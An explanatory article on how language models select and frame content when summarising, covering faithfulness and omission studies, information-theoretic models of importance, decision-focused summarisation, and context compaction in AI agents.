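# Selection and bias in summaries written by language models

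## What is a summary, and how does a language model write one?

A summary is a short text that lets a reader learn the main content of a longer text, or set of texts, without reading all of it. The longer text or set of texts is called the source. Programmers have tried to automate summarization since the mid-twentieth century. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini, now do much of this work.

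In *Automatic summarising*, Karen Sparck Jones (1998) defined a summary as a text that reduces the content of its source "by selection and/or generalisation on what is important in the source". Selection keeps some of the content and drops the rest. Generalisation replaces several particulars with one broader statement, as when "apples, pears and plums" becomes "fruit". A programmer can describe both operations fairly easily, but it is harder to define what is "important", because sentences aren't labelled by importance and counting words isn't enough to determine it. Sparck Jones noticed that the obvious test is circular. Manuals for professional abstracters told them to go back over the source and check that they had its main points, but anyone who can do that must already be able to tell what is important. Later in the paper, she widened the definition so that what belongs in a summary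 depends partly on its purpose.

### Lossless and lossy, extractive and abstractive

A summary is a lossy way of shortening a text, which means that part of the original is permanently lost. Lossless shortening lets a computer rebuild the original exactly. For example, a file that consists of the letter A two hundred times can be stored as "A, 200 times", and zip files work on the same principle. JPEG photographs are lossy, but they work well because engineers know a good deal about human eyes and can remove fine detail that people barely notice. The writer of a summary seldom knows the reader that well, and a detail that bores one reader may be the only one another wanted.

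Take a short source, invented for the purpose:

> The council ran a free evening bus for six months. Passenger numbers doubled. Most of the new passengers had walked before. The service cost twice its budget, and the drivers' union asked the council to fix the rota before any renewal.

An extractive summary copies sentences from the source unchanged: "The council ran a free evening bus for six months. Passenger numbers doubled." An abstractive summary puts the content into new words: "A six-month free evening bus drew many new riders but ran far over budget. Drivers want a better rota before it continues." Language models usually write abstractive summaries. A reader couldn't reconstruct the source from either summary; for example, "far over budget" doesn't give the amount.

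### Three ways to go wrong

Suppose a summary of the bus trial contained the sentence "The bus took cars off the road," though nothing in the source is about cars. The summary would be unfaithful, because a faithful summary contains only what the source supports. Researchers often call such an unsupported statement a hallucination. Coverage is how much of the source's content reaches the summary. The extractive version above, for example, leaves out the cost. Summaries can also differ in framing, even when they include the same facts. "Twice as many people rode the free bus, which cost more than planned" and "The free bus blew its budget, though more people rode it" are based on the same two facts, but they will give a reader different opinions of the council.

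A summary can be completely faithful to its source and still mislead. Both sentences of the extractive version are true, but a councillor who read only those two would probably vote to renew the bus without knowing that it had cost double or that most of its new passengers used to walk.

In *What's Left Unsaid?*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied this effect in news previews, the headline and picture that people see on social media before they click. News outlets wrote these previews, not models, but the mechanism is the same. In one example, the preview suggests a coordinated crackdown on illegal actors, while the full article is about public concern that the operations were too aggressive and hit ordinary immigrants. The researchers had two language models compare the impression each preview gives with the impression its article gives, and built a set of 6,000 previews, half of them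 misleading. They chose that proportion, so it doesn't show how common misleading previews are. The false impression usually came from missing background, and less often from a complete change of angle.

The categories sometimes overlap. *Reasoning About the Unsaid* (2025) sorts omissions in news into eight types, and one of them, omissions that make a risk look smaller than it is, could equally count as framing.

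The most common fault seems to depend on the material. *Faithful by Design* (Williams, 2026) scored different faults separately in summaries of clinical trials by GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. A single annotator marked 51 cases on a scale from 1 (a clear violation) to 3 (no problem). Unsupported claims had the worst average score, 1.55, while selective reporting, meaning undue emphasis on favourable results, averaged 2.71. Williams groups all of these faults under "faithfulness", a broader use of the word than usual. The pattern looks different in hospital records. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 147 AI-written chart summaries in which clinicians flagged 46 omissions and only 5 hallucinations.

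Source length may explain part of the gap. Williams gave the models a record with seven fields and asked for 150 to 200 words, so there was comparatively little to leave out. Each hospital stay in Lin and colleagues' own data has about 580 sentences of notes. But one annotator's marks are weak evidence, and the two studies counted faults differently.

Omissions are also harder to find. To check faithfulness, a reviewer looks in the source for the basis of each statement in the summary. Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026) point out in *COVERAGE-TRACE* that an omission leaves nothing in the summary to inspect. To find one, the reviewer has to start from the source and decide which parts of it mattered.

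Lin and colleagues define omissions in terms of salience and coverage. Salience is the probability that a clinician would include a sentence's content in the summary, and coverage is whether the summary contains it. An omission is a sentence with high salience and no coverage. This definition is exact, but it reflects a choice to let past clinicians judge what is important, since their program learned salience from the summaries that doctors had written for 5,000 hospital admissions. For each of 25 summaries by Gemini 2.5 Pro, the researchers showed two clinicians the program's ten strongest candidates for omissions. On average, at least one of the clinicians confirmed 5.6 of the ten as real omissions.

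### From source to summary, one word at a time

A model starts from a single text that contains an instruction, such as "Summarise this report in two sentences", and the source. Both have to fit in the context window, which is the most text the model can take in at once. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers.

These numbers pass through a stack of layers, each of which uses a mechanism called attention to mix information between tokens. For every token, the layer computes three lists of numbers, which *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) calls the query, key and value vectors. The better one token's query matches an earlier token's key, the more that earlier token's value contributes to the calculation. After the words "The service cost", for example, the model can draw heavily on "twice its budget"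 from the source.

At the top of the stack comes a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the whole calculation again on the slightly longer text. The loop ends when the model produces a stop signal or reaches a length limit. In symbols, if X is the source with its instruction and s₁, s₂, … sₙ are the tokens of the summary, then

P(s₁ … sₙ | X) = P(s₁ | X) × P(s₂ | X, s₁) × … × P(sₙ | X, s₁ … sₙ₋₁)

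Each factor depends on the source and on the words already in place. If a summary of the bus trial opens with "Passenger numbers doubled", every later word continues a text that began by reporting a success. Selection is a by-product of many small choices about the next word. The model does not list the source's sentences and score their importance at any point in the loop.

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) warns against reading attention weights as the missing list, because they are no causal guarantee of where information flows. They do carry some signal. Mishra (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of GPT-like Models on Summarization Tasks*, compared models before and after training on summarisation and found that attention grew more concentrated in 62% of the attention heads, the parallel units that compute it. So the training seems to teach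 some sort of selection, but more concentrated attention is still far from a ranking that a person could read and dispute.

Karkehabadi and colleagues tried to measure selection by changing one fact in the source, keeping the summary fixed, and calculating how far the summary's average log probability per token fell under the formula above. A large fall suggests that the summary depends on that fact. With one altered fact per test, the method scored 0.71 to 0.78 at distinguishing summaries that contained a fact from summaries that omitted it, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The score dropped to about 0.6 after a correction for changes in wording alone.

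A user can ask the model to list the main points before it writes the summary, but the model generates that list token by token too, so the list isn't a record of the model's internal calculation. Researchers mostly infer a model's priorities from its behaviour. *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models* (2025), for example, infers them from what remains as summaries get shorter.

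The older text-extraction systems that Sparck Jones surveyed in 1998 picked whole sentences by some mix of statistics, location and cue words. Such a program might give a sentence points for containing the document's most frequent words, for starting a paragraph, and for including a phrase like "in conclusion", then copy out the highest-scoring sentences. Fact-extraction systems instead filled in a form that the designer had drawn up beforehand, which for an earthquake report might include the place, magnitude and death toll. In both cases, an outsider could look up why something was missing: it had scored too low, or the form had no field for it. The rules were crude and the extracts often read badly. Language models write much better prose, but an outsider can't see the rule by which they select what to include.

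### Is summarisation a solved problem?

Summaries written by language models are now widely used. Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries that appear with search results, had more than 2.5 billion users by the company's own count, Fortune (2026) reported in May 2026. Its companion feature, AI Mode, had over a billion users a month, according to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai (2026), in *Q2 2026 earnings call*. Some newspapers also print generated summaries. Deccan Chronicle's *Google’s AI Overviews Hits 2 Billion Users* carries a summary of itself labelled "AI-generated, newsroom-reviewed". Lin and colleagues name three systems that summarise patients' records, from the software company Epic, Stanford and Penn Medicine. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) adds meeting recaps, legal discovery and the analysis of company earnings calls. Models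 also summarise care workers' case notes and responses to public consultations. AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves, may replace their own working history with a summary when it outgrows the context window, which is called compaction.

The title of Liu and colleagues' paper is a reply to *Summarization is (Almost) Dead*, by Pu, Gao and Wan (2023). That earlier paper compared summaries by GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with human ones on five tasks, from news to computer code. For each task, two annotators chose between pairs of summaries of 50 sources. They preferred the models' summaries on all five. In a separate count of errors, the human summaries of multi-article news contained 62 hallucinations and GPT-4's contained 5. Pu and colleagues concluded that most conventional research on summarisation was no longer necessary. In a small comparison reported in *Can Large Language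 Model Summarizers Adapt to Diverse Scientific Communication Goals?*, models received 83% of the votes for best summary of a scientific paper, but Fonseca and Cohen (2024) expressly declined to call the models superior.

People who call summarization solved tend to cite three findings, all of which Liu and colleagues dispute. The first is that readers prefer the models' summaries overall, but someone who gives a single verdict cannot easily separate smooth prose from useful content. The second is that language models acting as judges prefer them too, but such judges tend to favour text like their own. The third is that models hallucinate less than human writers, but the way errors are counted matters. If summaries are checked only against the source, every outside fact counts as an error, including correct background that a human writer added on purpose. Pu and colleagues found that 73% of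 the errors in human-written summaries of multi-article news were information absent from the source, but their count does not show how much of it was false.

Liu and colleagues therefore had annotators score informativeness, faithfulness, coherence and conciseness one by one before ranking the summaries. The test covered 1,820 sources, among them Chinese web novels, science papers and EU laws in 24 languages, and five models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Human summaries beat each model in 66% to 90% of comparisons. They led on informativeness and faithfulness by 0.17 to 0.51 points on a five-point scale, and trailed GPT and Claude on coherence by 0.13 to 0.25. The published human summaries might have been in the models' training data, so 81 people wrote 120 new ones, and with these the human lead on content grew. When the models had to list the main claims before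 writing, the human win rate on informativeness fell from 71% to 66%.

The models were compared with a high human standard. The new writers had up to two hours for each summary and could consult reference works, and most people don't get their summaries that way. The human lead may also not last, because Liu and colleagues call their results a snapshot of models they used between March and May 2026, and Google had released newer ones by July. The objection about preference is stronger because it applies whether people or models score higher. Any reader can tell whether a summary flows, but only someone with the source open can tell whether it contains what mattered, and even the annotators who had it open had to score by their own idea of what was important.

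## Why can no single summary serve every purpose?

Two people can disagree about what a summary should contain and both be right, if they want it for different purposes. Sparck Jones sorted the influences on a summary into facts about the source, features of the summary, and the summary's purpose. She thought purpose mattered most, and split it into situation, audience and use.

### Situation, audience and use

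Situation is the setting in which people will use the summary. Sometimes the writer knows in advance who will read the summary, when and why, as when a company shortens its product descriptions for the marketing department before a sales drive. Often nobody knows these things in advance. A journal of technical abstracts may cover a narrow subject, but its editors can't predict why somebody will look up a particular abstract.

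Audience means the kind of reader, including how much that reader knows about the subject. Lawyers who read a journal of legal abstracts have much more in common than the readers of a mass-market magazine. Sparck Jones warned against assuming that a summary has the same audience as its source. For example, a summary of a technical financial report may have to simplify it drastically for the general public.

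Readers use summaries in different ways. Some want to decide whether to open the source, some want a preview before reading it, and some have already read it and want a reminder. Others will never open the source, so the summary has to replace it. A synopsis for students about to take a lecture course can concentrate on the aims of the course, but a student who misses the lectures needs to know what the lecturer taught.

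Because these factors vary so much, Sparck Jones called the general-purpose summary an "ignis fatuus", a will-o'-the-wisp. She argued that even a "basic" summary, which reflects the source and shrinks everything in proportion, has hidden assumptions, for instance that its readers know as much as the readers the author had in mind. This is usually true for the abstract of a scientific paper, but not when a patient finds the abstract online.

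Her main example is a service that sends public librarians summaries of book reviews to help them decide what to buy. The service doesn't know the individual librarians, their interests vary widely, and they may not be able to get the review itself. She concluded that the summary should cover the whole review, indicating which aspects of the book the reviewer discussed and what the reviewer thought of it. Knowing the purpose also makes it possible to test the summary. If librarians who read only the summary buy the same books as librarians who read the review, the summary has served its purpose, and nobody needs to decide which sentences of the review were important. The test requires many librarians and many books to separate the effect of the summary from that of other factors, such as prices.

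Even a well-designed summary may suit some readers better than others. In a 2007 review of the field, Sparck Jones described how the *British Medical Journal* summarised its contents. It used the opening lines for editorials and news, but gave research papers abstracts under fixed headings because readers wanted the test results in a clear and convenient form. Yet doctors following up an old topic got the same abstract as those looking for a new one.

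### Two facts from a drug trial

In an invented example of this conflict, a report on a drug trial contains five facts, and its summary has room for two. Three readers each divide ten points among the facts according to how much each fact would help them.

| Fact | Doctor of an 80-year-old | Insurer | Safety regulator | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: average benefit | 3 | 4 | 1 | 8 |
| B: rare serious harm | 2 | 1 | 6 | 9 |
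| C: price | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| D: over-75s excluded | 5 | 0 | 2 | 7 |
| E: method detail | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

A summary's score for a reader is the sum of that reader's points for the two facts in it. These are five of the ten possible summaries:

| Summary | Doctor | Insurer | Regulator | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A + D | 8 | 4 | 3 | 15 |
| A + C | 3 | 9 | 1 | 13 |
| B + D | 7 | 1 | 8 | 16 |
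| A + B | 5 | 5 | 7 | 17 |
| C + E | 0 | 5 | 1 | 6 |

The doctor does best with A+D, since the average benefit may not apply to an 80-year-old patient if the trial excluded everyone over 75. The insurer does best with A+C and the regulator with B+D. Someone who had to write one summary for all three might add up the points and choose A+B, which has the highest total but isn't the best summary for any of them. Every statement in it would be true, but the doctor would learn about the benefit and the harm without learning that the trial excluded patients over 75.

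A summary's purpose still rules out many selections, even when it leaves more than one to choose from. C+E, for example, is worse than A+B for the doctor and the regulator and no better for the insurer, so none of these readers has a reason to prefer it.

The total of 17 also depends on the value judgement that a point for the insurer is worth as much as a point for the doctor. Suppose the writer counts the doctor's points twice, because a patient's health is at stake. A+B then scores 22, and both A+D and B+D overtake it with 23. Giving each reader ten points was a similar judgement, since it treats all three as having the same amount to gain. Arithmetic can't justify either choice, and any standard of fairness between groups involves choices of the same kind.

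The conflict between readers is severe when the summary is very short compared with what they need, and it fades as the length limit increases. With room for three facts, A+B+D gives the doctor all 10 points and the regulator 9, the most it can get from three facts, but the insurer still gets only 5. With room for four, A+B+C+D gives the doctor and the regulator 10 each and the insurer 9.

### Rate-distortion theory needs a measure of loss

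Information theory has a branch for lossy shortening, called rate-distortion theory. The rate is the amount of information that the shortened version keeps. The distortion is a number for how bad it is to receive a particular shortened version in place of a particular original. If X is the original, X̃ the shortened version and d the distortion, the theory gives the lowest possible rate for any average distortion D that the user will tolerate:

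R(D) = the smallest I(X; X̃) among all ways of shortening with average d(X, X̃) ≤ D

Here I(X; X̃) is the mutual information, meaning how much X̃ reduces uncertainty about X.

Arda and Yener (2025), in *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Summarization*, adapted this theory to text. In ordinary data compression, only the size of the compressed file matters because nobody reads it, but people read summaries, so Arda and Yener measured distortion directly between the summary and the source. They started with a toy language with four equally likely sources, 0000, 0001, 0011 and 0111. The permitted summaries are 0, 1, 00 and 111, and a table gives the distortion for each pair of summary and source.

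If the summary can have only one character, the best policy is to write 0 for 0000 and 1 for everything else. According to the table, the distortions are then 0, 0, 1 and 2, which average 0.75. With two characters, the average falls to 0.25, and with three it falls to zero.

These results depend on the table, which lists a distortion of 2 for the summary 1 of the source 0111 and a distortion of 3 for the summary 0. Swapping those two numbers would make 0 the better one-character summary of 0111, without any change to the source. The theory determines the best summaries for a given table, but not which table to use. For the drug trial, a natural measure of distortion is the number of points a summary leaves out. By that measure, A+D has a distortion of 2 for the doctor, 6 for the insurer and 7 for the regulator.

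Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*, considered this the main problem with rate-distortion theory. An arbitrary measure of distortion, they pointed out, amounts to an arbitrary choice of which features matter. They proposed that the user should instead name a second variable, Y, which is whatever the user wants to find out. With a recording of speech, Y could be the words, in which case a transcript keeps everything relevant and discards the sound of the voice. If Y is the identity of the speaker, the voice is exactly what the user needs. Their method then looks for the shortened version that minimises

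I(X̃; X) − β × I(X̃; Y)

The first term penalises detail about the source, and the second rewards information about Y. The number β sets the weight of the second term relative to the first. When β is zero, every source gets the same summary, and as β grows the method keeps finer detail. A measure of distortion follows from the mathematics, based on how much predictions about Y differ between the shortened version and the original.

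This is an advance because users can often say what they want to know more easily than they can fill in a table of losses. But the user still has to choose Y and β. The doctor's Y might be what happens to 80-year-olds who take the drug, while the insurer's might be the cost of each successful treatment. The method also needs data on how X and Y occur together, and a trial that excluded people over 75 provides none for the doctor's Y.

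Real articles are harder to handle than strings of zeros and ones. Arda and Yener discuss a collection of about 300,000 news articles, which is far too few to estimate the probability of every possible text. They therefore used a language model to convert texts and summaries into lists of numbers, called embeddings, and assumed that the embeddings follow a bell-shaped distribution. They measured distortion as the squared distance between the embeddings of the summary and the source. Earlier work found that such measures agree well with people's judgements of how similar two texts are. But similarity to the source isn't the same as usefulness, and a summary gets the same score whether its reader is a doctor or an insurer.

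### A weather report with weights

*An information theoretic model for summarization, and some basic results* (Graves, Ning and Basu, 2019) includes importance in its definition of the summarization problem. The source is a weather report written as a checklist, with a yes or no for high winds, high UV, heavy rain, snow, low visibility, smog and a typhoon. A summary gives the answers for a fixed number of these items.

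On a day with both a typhoon and high UV, those two items make a good summary. A typhoon implies high winds, heavy rain and low visibility, and makes snow very unlikely, so the reader can infer most of the rest. The points in the drug-trial example don't account for this, because they treat each fact as if it gave no information about the others.

The model imagines a reader who knows how common every combination of weather is. After seeing the summary, this reader works out the probability of each full report that is consistent with it. The designer of the system, meanwhile, lists the meanings that a report might have, such as "people will need extra layers" or "a serious weather event is happening", and gives each a semantic weight, a number for how important it is to convey. The loss from a summary is then

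loss = sum over the true meanings of: weight × (1 − probability the reader gives that meaning)

The best summary is the one with the smallest loss. As an invented example, suppose a summary has room for one item on a day with both a dangerous storm and a risk of sunburn. A reader who sees "typhoon: yes" is certain of the storm and gives a probability of 0.3 to there being a sunburn risk. A reader who sees "high UV: yes" is certain of the sunburn risk and gives the storm a probability of 0.1. For a sailor who gives the storm a weight of 8 and sunburn a weight of 2, the typhoon item has a loss of 2 × 0.7 = 1.4, and the UV item has a loss of 8 × 0.9 = 7.2, so the typhoon item is better. For a researcher on skin damage with the opposite weights, the losses are 5.6 and 1.8, so the UV item is better.

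Graves and colleagues also considered a program that doesn't know how common each kind of weather is. It can estimate this from past reports, and they proved that its loss, averaged over all possible weather patterns, approaches the minimum as the number of past reports grows. The designer still has to supply the weights, because even a century of weather records couldn't show that a typhoon matters more than sunburn.

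Graves and colleagues show in their conclusion that every summary is optimal for some set of weights. For any summary, we can give a weight of 1 to the meaning "today's report is one of those that fit this summary" and a weight of 0 to everything else. Anyone who reads the summary is certain of that meaning, so the loss is zero and no other summary can do better. Graves and colleagues remarked that this is hardly enlightening and offered it as a sign of how general their model is. But it means that a company that calls its summaries "optimal" tells readers nothing unless it also says what it gave weight to. C+E would be optimal for someone who cared only about the price and the method, but none of the three readers of the drug trial has those weights.

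The model leaves out generalisation and framing, because its sources consist of yes-or-no items that its summaries can only copy. It also assumes that the reader knows nothing about how the program chooses what to include, so the reader never draws conclusions from what a summary omits. Real readers guess how the program chooses, and if a summary of a drug trial doesn't mention side effects, many will conclude that there were none worth mentioning.

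### What the reader already knows

Peyrard (2018), in *A Simple Theoretical Model of Importance for Summarization*, tried to derive importance from more basic principles. The model treats a text as a collection of semantic units, which are the smallest pieces of information in it. For each unit, d is its share of the source, and k is its share of what the reader already knows. Peyrard set four requirements:

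- If two units have the same share of the source, the one the reader knows less well is more important.
- If the reader knows two units equally well, the one with the larger share of the source is more important.
- The contributions of d and k combine by addition when measured as information, as in Shannon's theory.
- The importance of all the units adds up to 1.

Only formulas of one form satisfy all four:

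importance = (1/C) × d^α / k^β

C is the constant that makes the total equal 1. The numbers α and β set how strongly the share of the source and the reader's ignorance count.

If α = β = 1 and a unit makes up a fifth of the source (d = 0.2), then before the division by C it scores 0.2 / 0.1 = 2 for a reader with k = 0.1 and 0.2 / 0.4 = 0.5 for a reader with k = 0.4. The unit is therefore four times as important to the reader who knows less about it, though the final ratio may not be exactly four because C also differs between readers. If β were 2, the ratio before dividing by C would be sixteen.

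Peyrard used k to represent more than a reader's knowledge. A program can represent a reader's interests by setting k low for the topics that interest them, as if they knew little about those topics, and it can treat a search query the same way. For someone who has read yesterday's articles and wants only the news since then, k describes the content of those articles. This makes the formula flexible, but it also means that k specifies most of the summary's purpose, and the four requirements don't determine k, α, β or the semantic units. Peyrard called the background knowledge and the choice of units free parameters.

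One proposal was to learn k from human judgements. Data from many people would produce a profile of a generic reader, data from one profession would produce a profile of a typical member, and data from one person would produce a personal profile. The personal profile avoids the problem in the drug-trial example, but the generic profile does not, because a summary that suits the average reader may be nobody's first choice.

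The link between importance and novelty is also questionable. A doctor may already know that a patient is allergic to penicillin and still want the allergy mentioned in every summary of that patient's record. If a reader has never come across a unit, k is zero and the formula is undefined.

### When is one summary better for everybody?

In *Comparison of Experiments* (1951), the statistician David Blackwell studied the more general question of when one source of information is at least as good as another for every possible decision. He called experiment M more informative than experiment N if, whatever the decision, a decision-maker could achieve anything with the result of M that they could achieve with the result of N. An experiment here is anything that gives a signal about an unknown state of the world, so a summary counts as one.

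N is a garbling of M if someone with only the signal from M could produce the signal from N by following a fixed rule, possibly using a coin or dice. By Blackwell's theorem, M is at least as good as N for every decision exactly when N is a garbling of M.

One half of the proof is simple. A person who has M can always garble it to get N, and then do whatever they would have done with N. The other half, that a garbling rule must exist if M is never worse, is much harder to prove, as Rauh, Banerjee and colleagues (2017) remark in *Coarse-graining and the Blackwell Order*. In 1951 Blackwell could prove this only for cases with two possible states of the world. In *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, Blackwell (1953) credited Sherman and Stein with the result for experiments with finitely many outcomes, gave a new proof, and extended the result to experiments with infinitely many outcomes.

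QuantEcon's online lecture *Blackwell's Theorem on Comparing Experiments* has a numerical example that could describe a drug trial. If the drug works, the trial gives a good, mixed or bad result with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If the drug is useless, the probabilities are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. Suppose someone shortens the result to "positive" or "negative", and tosses a coin when it is mixed. A working drug then gets "positive" with probability 0.6 + 0.15 = 0.75, and a useless one with probability 0.25. The shortened result is a garbling of the full one, and no rule can recover the full result from it, because a reader who sees "positive" can't tell whether the result was good or mixed.

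A summary written from the source alone adds no information to it. So for an ideal reader with unlimited time, the source is at least as good as any summary of it, whatever the decision. For the same reason, having two pieces of information is at least as good for that reader as having only one of them.

Blackwell's theorem is less useful when two summaries contain different facts. The doctor's score is 8 for A+D and 3 for A+C, while the insurer's scores are 4 and 9. If these scores represent the value of the decisions each reader could make, the two readers have strictly opposite preferences. *Lower Bounds for Prior Independent Algorithms* (2021) explains that when two people strictly prefer opposite signals, neither signal can be a garbling of the other. The theorem therefore can't rank A+D against A+C. It can't place A+B above C+E either, because some reader may need the price and the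 method.

Rauh and colleagues give a pair of signals that shows this can happen even with a single yes-or-no question. Suppose the question is whether a drug causes a certain harm. One signal never misses the harm but gives a false alarm for 10% of safe drugs. The other never gives a false alarm but misses the harm for 10% of dangerous drugs. Neither is a garbling of the other. A regulator whose main concern is catching every dangerous drug would want the first signal, while a patient with no alternative treatment might prefer the second.

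A summary with more information about the source can be less useful for a particular decision. In another example from Rauh and colleagues, the unknown state has three possible values, and in one of them the decision-maker gains nothing whatever they do. Of the two signals available, the one that leaves less uncertainty about the state, on average, is worth 3/8 to the decision-maker and the other is worth 1/2, because the extra information is mostly about the state in which the decision makes no difference. Similarly, a summary could be full of method detail and not help the doctor decide whether to prescribe.

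Blackwell's framework also assumes that readers know how often each signal appears in each state, reason perfectly, and need no time or effort to read. For such readers, two signals that differ only in their labels are equivalent. The two descriptions of the bus trial, one that led with the extra passengers and one that used the phrase "blew its budget", would count as the same summary if readers could work out the same facts from both.

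### Could the source set the standard?

All these models rely on something outside the source. A critic might answer that the source already contains a neutral standard. A program could count what the source repeats, or look for sentences that resemble many of the others, without any information about the reader.

Sparck Jones argued in her 1998 paper that writers emphasise and repeat what they want readers to remember, so a program that only partly understands a text should still catch most of the important content. This is a sensible approach for a reader who wants to know what the author was trying to get across, but that is only one purpose. A drug trial report might mention the average benefit in the title, abstract, results and discussion, but the exclusion of over-75s only once, in the methods. A summary based on counting repetitions would omit the exclusion, which is the fact that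 a doctor treating a patient over 75 needs most. A measure of centrality would probably omit it too, because no other sentence in the report is much like it.

Frequency is a poor guide to importance in the weather report too. Graves and colleagues point out that smog may be rarer than a typhoon, but if both occur on the same day, the report should mention the typhoon rather than the smog.

Peyrard tested some of these measures on news summaries from two evaluations, in 2008 and 2009, in which human assessors had scored more than fifty summarisation programs each year. The test compared each measure's ranking of the summaries with the assessors' ranking, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. For ordinary summaries, a measure based on frequent word pairs scored 0.18, a measure of centrality 0.20, and Peyrard's formula 0.29. For summaries aimed at readers who had already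 seen ten earlier articles, the scores were 0.14, 0.16 and 0.21. Frequency and centrality are therefore only weakly related to what people consider important.

The results support Peyrard's formula only modestly. In the test with earlier articles, the formula scored 0.211, while a 1969 method that combines frequency, cue words, position and overlap with the title scored 0.205. Peyrard used single words as semantic units and a rough guess at the reader's knowledge, so a refined version might score higher. The assessors are not a neutral standard either. In her 2007 review, Sparck Jones cited a 1961 experiment in which people disagreed about which sentences to extract from a source. She blamed the instruction to mark important content, which she called "unavoidably vague".

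Another way to look for neutrality is to give every piece of content the same weight. Claypoole, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *Document Understanding, Measurement, and Manipulation Using Category Theory*, represent a document by the questions it can answer. The distance between two documents is

distance = 1 − (questions that both can answer) / (questions that at least one can answer)

If each of the five facts in the drug trial answers a different question, any two-fact summary answers two of the five questions, so its distance from the report is 1 − 2/5 = 0.6. All ten possible two-fact summaries have this distance, so we can't use this measure to choose between them.

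Splitting the facts into smaller questions breaks the tie, but it favours facts that divide into more questions. Suppose the method detail answers four questions: how many patients there were, how long the trial lasted, how the researchers assigned the treatments and which statistical test they used. The report now answers eight questions. A summary with the method detail and one other fact answers five of them and has a distance of 0.375, while every other summary has a distance of 0.75. The fact that mattered least to the three readers now counts the most. Claypoole and colleagues accept that somebody has to judge when two questions overlap, and they use large pretrained models to do this. If every question has equal weight, the way the facts are divided into questions determines how much each fact matters, and this is harder to notice than explicit weights would be.

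A better objection to the emphasis on purpose is that one summary may be good enough for many uses even if it isn't the best for any. Sparck Jones accepted this for at least one use. In experiments where people used summaries to decide whether a search result was relevant, very different summaries worked equally well. She thought this was because the task was undemanding, and warned against treating the result as evidence about other tasks. She also noted that even for searching, one experiment had found that summaries built around the user's query worked better than ready-made ones.

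Experiments can measure how much a reader loses by using a summary for a task its writer didn't plan for, and the loss is likely to depend on the task. A+B would probably be fine for a doctor deciding whether to read the trial report. But a doctor who prescribed the drug based on A+B would be giving it to an 80-year-old without knowing that the trial had tested it on nobody over 75.

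## What goes wrong when a summary is made before its use is known?

In *Decision-Focused Summarization*, Hsu and Tan (2021) measured this kind of loss with restaurant reviews. Most summarization programs of the time judged relevance from the text alone, so a summary of a patient's notes might mention a knee injury when the doctor wanted to assess the risk of pancreatic cancer. Selecting only the sentences about the pancreas would leave out the patient's smoking history, which also matters. Hsu and Tan wanted a program that could learn from past cases which information is relevant to a decision.

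### Ten reviews and a forecast

Their source was the first ten reviews of a restaurant on Yelp, and the decision was a forecast of its average rating after fifty reviews. They trained a model, f, to make this forecast from all ten reviews. Their summarizer, DecSum, then picked sentences one at a time, trying to keep three penalties low:

- The logarithm of |f(summary) − f(all ten reviews)|. This is low when the model makes nearly the same forecast from the summary as from the full text.
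- The logarithm of the distance between two sets of forecasts, one from each sentence of the summary and one from each sentence of the reviews. This is low when a restaurant with mixed reviews gets a mixed summary.
- The similarity between the sentences of the summary, which is low when they don't repeat each other.

To test the summaries on people, Hsu and Tan chose 200 pairs of restaurants. Both restaurants in a pair were in the same city and had the same average rating over their first ten reviews, but their ratings differed by at least one star after fifty. Participants read a summary of about 50 tokens for each restaurant and guessed which one would be rated higher after fifty reviews. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time. Participants were right 54.7% of the time with DecSum, 50.7% with randomly chosen sentences, and 49.7% with PreSumm, a program that selects sentences from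 the text alone.

PreSumm tended to choose praise. For one pair of restaurants in Tempe, Arizona, it chose only positive sentences, while DecSum included a complaint about one of them, an IHOP, which turned out to have the lower rating.

A gain of about five points is small, and the model was much better at using the summaries than people were. It picked the right restaurant in 85.5% of the same pairs when given DecSum's summaries, the same as with the full reviews. DecSum's summaries were also less grammatical and coherent than PreSumm's, so a reader who judged them by their prose would probably have preferred PreSumm's, even though those were useless for the forecast.

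Hsu and Tan could build DecSum because they knew in advance what decision the summaries would support and had thousands of past examples of it. The software that runs an AI agent usually has neither kind of information when it shortens the agent's history.

### How compaction works

Most agents run in a loop, which Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Context Compaction Theory*, describe using OpenAI's coding agent Codex as their main example:

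1. The software sends the model the history so far, which includes the user's messages, the model's earlier replies and the results of its actions.
2. The model replies, and may request another action, such as opening a file or running a test.
3. The software carries out the action, adds the reply and the result to the history, and returns to step 1.
4. When the history passes a threshold, for example 95% of the context window, the software asks a model to summarise it. From then on it sends the summary in place of the history.

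The history then grows again until it triggers another summary, which is partly a summary of the previous one. Codex displays a warning that repeated compaction can make the model less accurate.

Suppose a user asks Codex to fix an error in a file. The agent reads the file, changes line 42 and runs the tests, and the long test output triggers compaction. If the summary leaves out which tests failed, the agent may never finish the repair. If it leaves out the change to line 42, the agent may have no record that it already chose a fix.

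The software usually keeps the full history on disk, so in principle it could write a new summary for every question. Tirmazi and colleagues calculate the cost for an 800,000-token history and a 100,000-token summary. At Anthropic's July 2026 prices for its Claude Fable 5 model, each summary would cost $8 for reading and $5 for writing, and the writing alone would take about 26 minutes. Most developers therefore carry the old summary forward, and whatever it omitted no longer reaches the model.

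### Why some later question must fail

Suppose a history settles n independent yes-or-no facts, and the user may later ask about any one of them. There are 2ⁿ possible histories. The number of different summaries shorter than n bits, counting the empty one, is

1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2ⁿ⁻¹ = 2ⁿ − 1

With three facts, for example, there are eight histories but only seven summaries, so at least two histories must have the same summary. These two differ on at least one fact, and a model given only the summary can't determine which history it came from. If the model always gives the same answer about that fact, it is wrong for one of the two histories. If it answers at random, its chance of being right is at most 50% for at least one of them.

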